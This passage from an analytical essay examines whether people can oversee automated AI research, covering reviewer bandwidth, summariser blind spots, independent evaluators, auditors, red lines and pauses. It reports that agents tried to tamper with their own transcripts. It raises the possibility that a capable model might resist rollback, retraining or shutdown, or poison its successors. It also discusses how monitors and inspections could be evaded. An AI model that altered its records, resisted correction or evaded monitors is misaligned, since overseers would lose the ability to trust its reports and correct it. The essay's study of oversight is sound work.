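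Lermen contrasts the two kinds of research too sharply in places, since the agents of Chen and colleagues reduced even deception, as measured by hidden benchmarks. So a machine can already supply part of the reference for alignment, but it can't yet supply evidence about how a model behaves when it is sure nobody is testing it. People have little of that evidence either, so leaving them in the loop would not solve the problem by itself.

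### Choosing what to work on

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two said more specifically that a model can produce any number of ideas, but the difficulty is in telling the good ones from the bad. One interviewee, a doctoral student, said that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical.

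Anthropic replies that AI seldom advances through brilliant ideas. It says that researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and that Claude does this well. If that is right, a loop with mediocre taste could still make rapid progress. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested are evidence against this, because they gave up their ambitious aims within hours.

I expect machines to take over many of the technical choices, such as which experiment is most likely to improve a score. If a model also decided what the research is for, it might decide wisely, but people would have lost that decision rather than delegated it. OpenAI accepts that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement should depend on "informed democratic choices", though its own managers currently decide what to scale up or pause.

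### Reading one word in ten thousand

Lermen also estimates how much of an automated laboratory's output people could read. The estimate assumes 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second:

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 860 billion tokens a day

A thousand full-time reviewers, each reading 250 words a minute, could read about 86 million words a day, averaged over the week. Counting each word as one token, that is one in 10,000 of the agents' tokens. Global computing power has been doubling every seven months. If that continues and the number of agents grows at the same rate, the reviewers could read less than one in a million after four years.

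People would have to rely on summaries written by software. Lermen sees several weaknesses in this. Reviewers relax after the first few summaries turn out to be accurate. Monitors depend on reading the agents' reasoning, which may become harder to read as developers make models more efficient. And people need a trustworthy AI to write the summaries, although building one is among the goals of the research.

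The volume of output is less alarming than it looks, because inspectors have never examined everything a process produces. Inspectors at the Springfield Armory, for example, did not measure the metal shavings. Automated reviewers are also improving, and Anthropic's already finds bugs that the company's engineers missed.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the software would need to improve. Suppose it shortens the record in stages, and each stage cuts the text to a tenth and loses 5 percent of the remaining serious problems. Four stages shorten the text by a factor of 10,000 and keep 81 percent of the problems. Six stages shorten it by a factor of a million, enough to handle a hundred times as much output, but keep only 74 percent. To keep 81 percent over six stages, the software would have to lose about 3.4 percent per stage instead of 5, which is a modest improvement.

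The calculation assumes that the software loses problems at random. If the summariser overlooks something for the same reason the agent did, the problem disappears at the first stage every time. Better summaries of the same kind won't remove this blind error.

Random samples help because they bypass the summariser. If one record in 1,000 contains a certain fault, people who read 3,000 random records have a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once, whether the agents produced a million records or a billion. For a fault in one record per million, they would have to read about three million records for the same chance. In either case, they would also have to recognise the fault.

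A company has to store the records where agents can't alter them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts during the attack on Hugging Face. Machines could do much of this job if the records were protected, the reviewers had different origins and humans checked a sample. They would be worst at catching rare faults that all current models share.

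### Refusing and stopping

Programs can already reject work based on a score, as AIDE² did with most of its rewrites. Rejecting a model that scores well but seems dangerous takes authority. An AI evaluator inside a company would depend on managers for that authority, because they could change its threshold or replace it, much as the Soviet inspectors depended on their government.

If a flawed model fails today, its developer can go back to an earlier version, retrain it or pause. Lermen raises the possibility that a much more capable model would resist all three. Machine tools could not resist being scrapped, so the industrial cases provide no evidence for or against this.

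Software can also take over only part of the job of stopping a run. It can halt a run faster than a person can when a condition someone specified is met, but stopping for an unforeseen reason still depends on people. Anthropic suggests that future models might be wise enough to halt their own development if they could not make it safe. The models would then fill that gap, but people would have to rely on the models' judgement without being able to check it.

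### Carrying skill forward

An automated loop would keep its skill more easily than a machine shop, which loses skill when an experienced machinist retires. Developers can copy a model exactly, and Google DeepMind describes how scientists now write some of their know-how into text files that agents follow.

People would lose the skill they need to judge the loop from outside. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers could lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. Bainbridge raised the same concern about automated plants.

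Google DeepMind suggests that science students train for periods without agents, much as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. This could work, but it reduces output every year and helps only when something goes wrong. American toolmakers accepted a similar tradeoff when they kept skilled workers through slumps. They needed those workers when orders returned, whereas an AI company might not expect to need its researchers again. Of the six jobs, I think this is the one people are most likely to lose without anyone deciding to give it up.

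### Is AI a different kind of loop?

The software engineer Ramez Naam argued in 2010, in a passage Vinding quotes at length, that machines improving machines would be nothing new. Large groups of people and computers already do things that no individual could, and they use their latest products to make better ones. Intel's chips, for example, run the software that helps design its next chips. Yet growth at Intel and other large technology companies slowed as they got bigger.

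Vinding adds that such companies depend on the whole world economy, which supplies their tools, energy and materials. Hardware and energy would soon limit progress if a million times as many agents suddenly began writing software. The question would then be whether the entire economy can grow explosively. Vinding grants that economic growth has accelerated sharply in the past but thinks recent trends give reason for doubt.

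Naam's evidence is weaker than the argument, because a company's sales and workforce can level off while its products keep improving rapidly. The point about bottlenecks is stronger, and FANUC, Tesla and the self-copying machine shop all illustrate it.

Chan and colleagues accept that better chips help engineers design better chips, but they see two ways in which AI differs. AI can take over a growing share of the work of building its successor, and a company can deploy improved software almost immediately, while new hardware takes years. Their argument depends on a quantity called *r*, which compares the growth in AI research labour with the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1 and accelerates above it.

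Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If those values lasted and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But these estimates are very uncertain, and Chan and colleagues list several possible obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments or training runs that take months. They call the evidence on computing power mixed. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

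So Naam and Vinding may be wrong about speed, but the question is open. Even if they are right, their argument does not show whether the loop is safe without people. Thompson's compiler could have carried its hidden fault for decades, however fast new versions were built. A slower loop mainly gives outsiders more time to find the fault.

A bigger difference is how the work is divided. A Pentium could not design its successor or decide whether it was good enough to sell. In an automated AI laboratory, the model being sold could also build the next version and approve it, so a single flaw could affect all three roles. Chan and colleagues warn that a model with the wrong aims might "poison" the development of its successors.

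Compilers come closest to this because they are both product and worker, but people still decided what a compiler should do and when to replace it. The machine cases are therefore a good guide to inherited error but a poor one to deliberate evasion. The people in these histories are a better precedent for evasion. The Soviet managers who hid the specifications and the FANUC managers who sent modified parts to a regulator's test, for example, understood the inspection and had a reason to defeat it.

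### Why experts read the same evidence differently

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe took place in July 2025 at the invitation of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants often talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation proceeds:

- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research, and each gain speeds up the next.
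- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but improvements become too hard to find and progress levels off.
- **Amdahl's law:** The tasks that AI can't do set the pace.
- **Expanding pie:** Progress is fast, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

People on either side can fit awkward evidence into their view. When models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a sign of limited intelligence. Others blamed the software that connected the model to the computer and expected rapid improvement once someone fixed it. When AI takes over more tasks, people who expect fast progress think the rest will follow, while sceptics reply that AI took over the easy tasks first.

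The evidence from 2026 has not settled this disagreement. Google's finding of no significant acceleration and METR's estimate of a faster pace at Anthropic each fit more than one of the pictures. METR adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both organisations significantly uncertain.

Toner and colleagues suggest measures that might help, including how much computing power a company gives to experiments designed mainly by AI compared with those designed mainly by people. This would show how far managers trust the agents' judgement, whatever they say in public, but not whether that trust is justified.

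Field and colleagues found a similar division when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Still, 20 of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

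Both groups had explanations for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Academics had seen decades of broken promises about AI, and some worried about seeming like cranks. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, which need to impress investors. Any of these could produce the division, whichever group is right.

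The sample is small and far from random. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten came through professional contacts or recommendations. One researcher identified the themes alone, and Claude helped sort the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews are good evidence of the reasons informed people give but weak evidence of how common each opinion is. They also predate nearly all the company data from 2026.

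### Evaluators, auditors and pauses

A company could have a separate model evaluate its research, ideally one from another developer. The compiler case supports this, but Wheeler's method ends by comparing two files, which either match or don't. Two models asked whether a research result matters will often disagree for harmless reasons, and someone then has to decide between them. They may also agree only because they were trained on much the same text. Separate evaluators are therefore most useful for code, proofs and experiments with clear results. A company that used a competitor's model would also have to show it the company's secrets.

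Outside auditors could bring more independence. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of research that AI leads. This would go well beyond METR's assessment, for which METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The plan lets the evaluators see the work and report on it, but Anthropic does not say that they could reject a model.

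Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider going further and require independent evaluation before a company uses a new model internally. Companies use their best models for research before releasing them, so a model may already have helped build the next one by the time a customer can refuse it. Chan and colleagues also propose placing auditors or supervisors inside certain companies, and point to the American agencies that oversee nuclear plants and banks.

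The Soviet experience suggests that someone other than the company must employ such auditors, and that this employer must be willing to lose output when they say no. A government racing another country might be no more willing than Gorbachev's was. FANUC's case suggests that auditors must also know the product well enough to question the choice of tests, and much of that knowledge is inside the companies.

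Some people would prefer a red line, a fixed limit that triggers a strong response from developers or governments. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were divided on this. One called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another said that the more precise a red line is, the less it corresponds to the danger people care about. The inspectors' gauges had a similar strength and weakness, since anyone could apply them but they couldn't detect a fault that nobody had designed them to measure. Almost all the interviewees supported some form of transparency, which is easier to agree on but doesn't stop anything by itself.

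A verifiable pause would be the strongest brake. Anthropic argues that it would have to cover several leading developers in more than one country, each able to confirm that the others had stopped. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Countries have verified arms agreements before, but they took decades to build the methods and the trust. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that checking compliance would be "a nightmare".

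OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests a pause also has to cover the models researchers would switch to. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, which would help only if inspectors could tell those workloads from ordinary ones. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.
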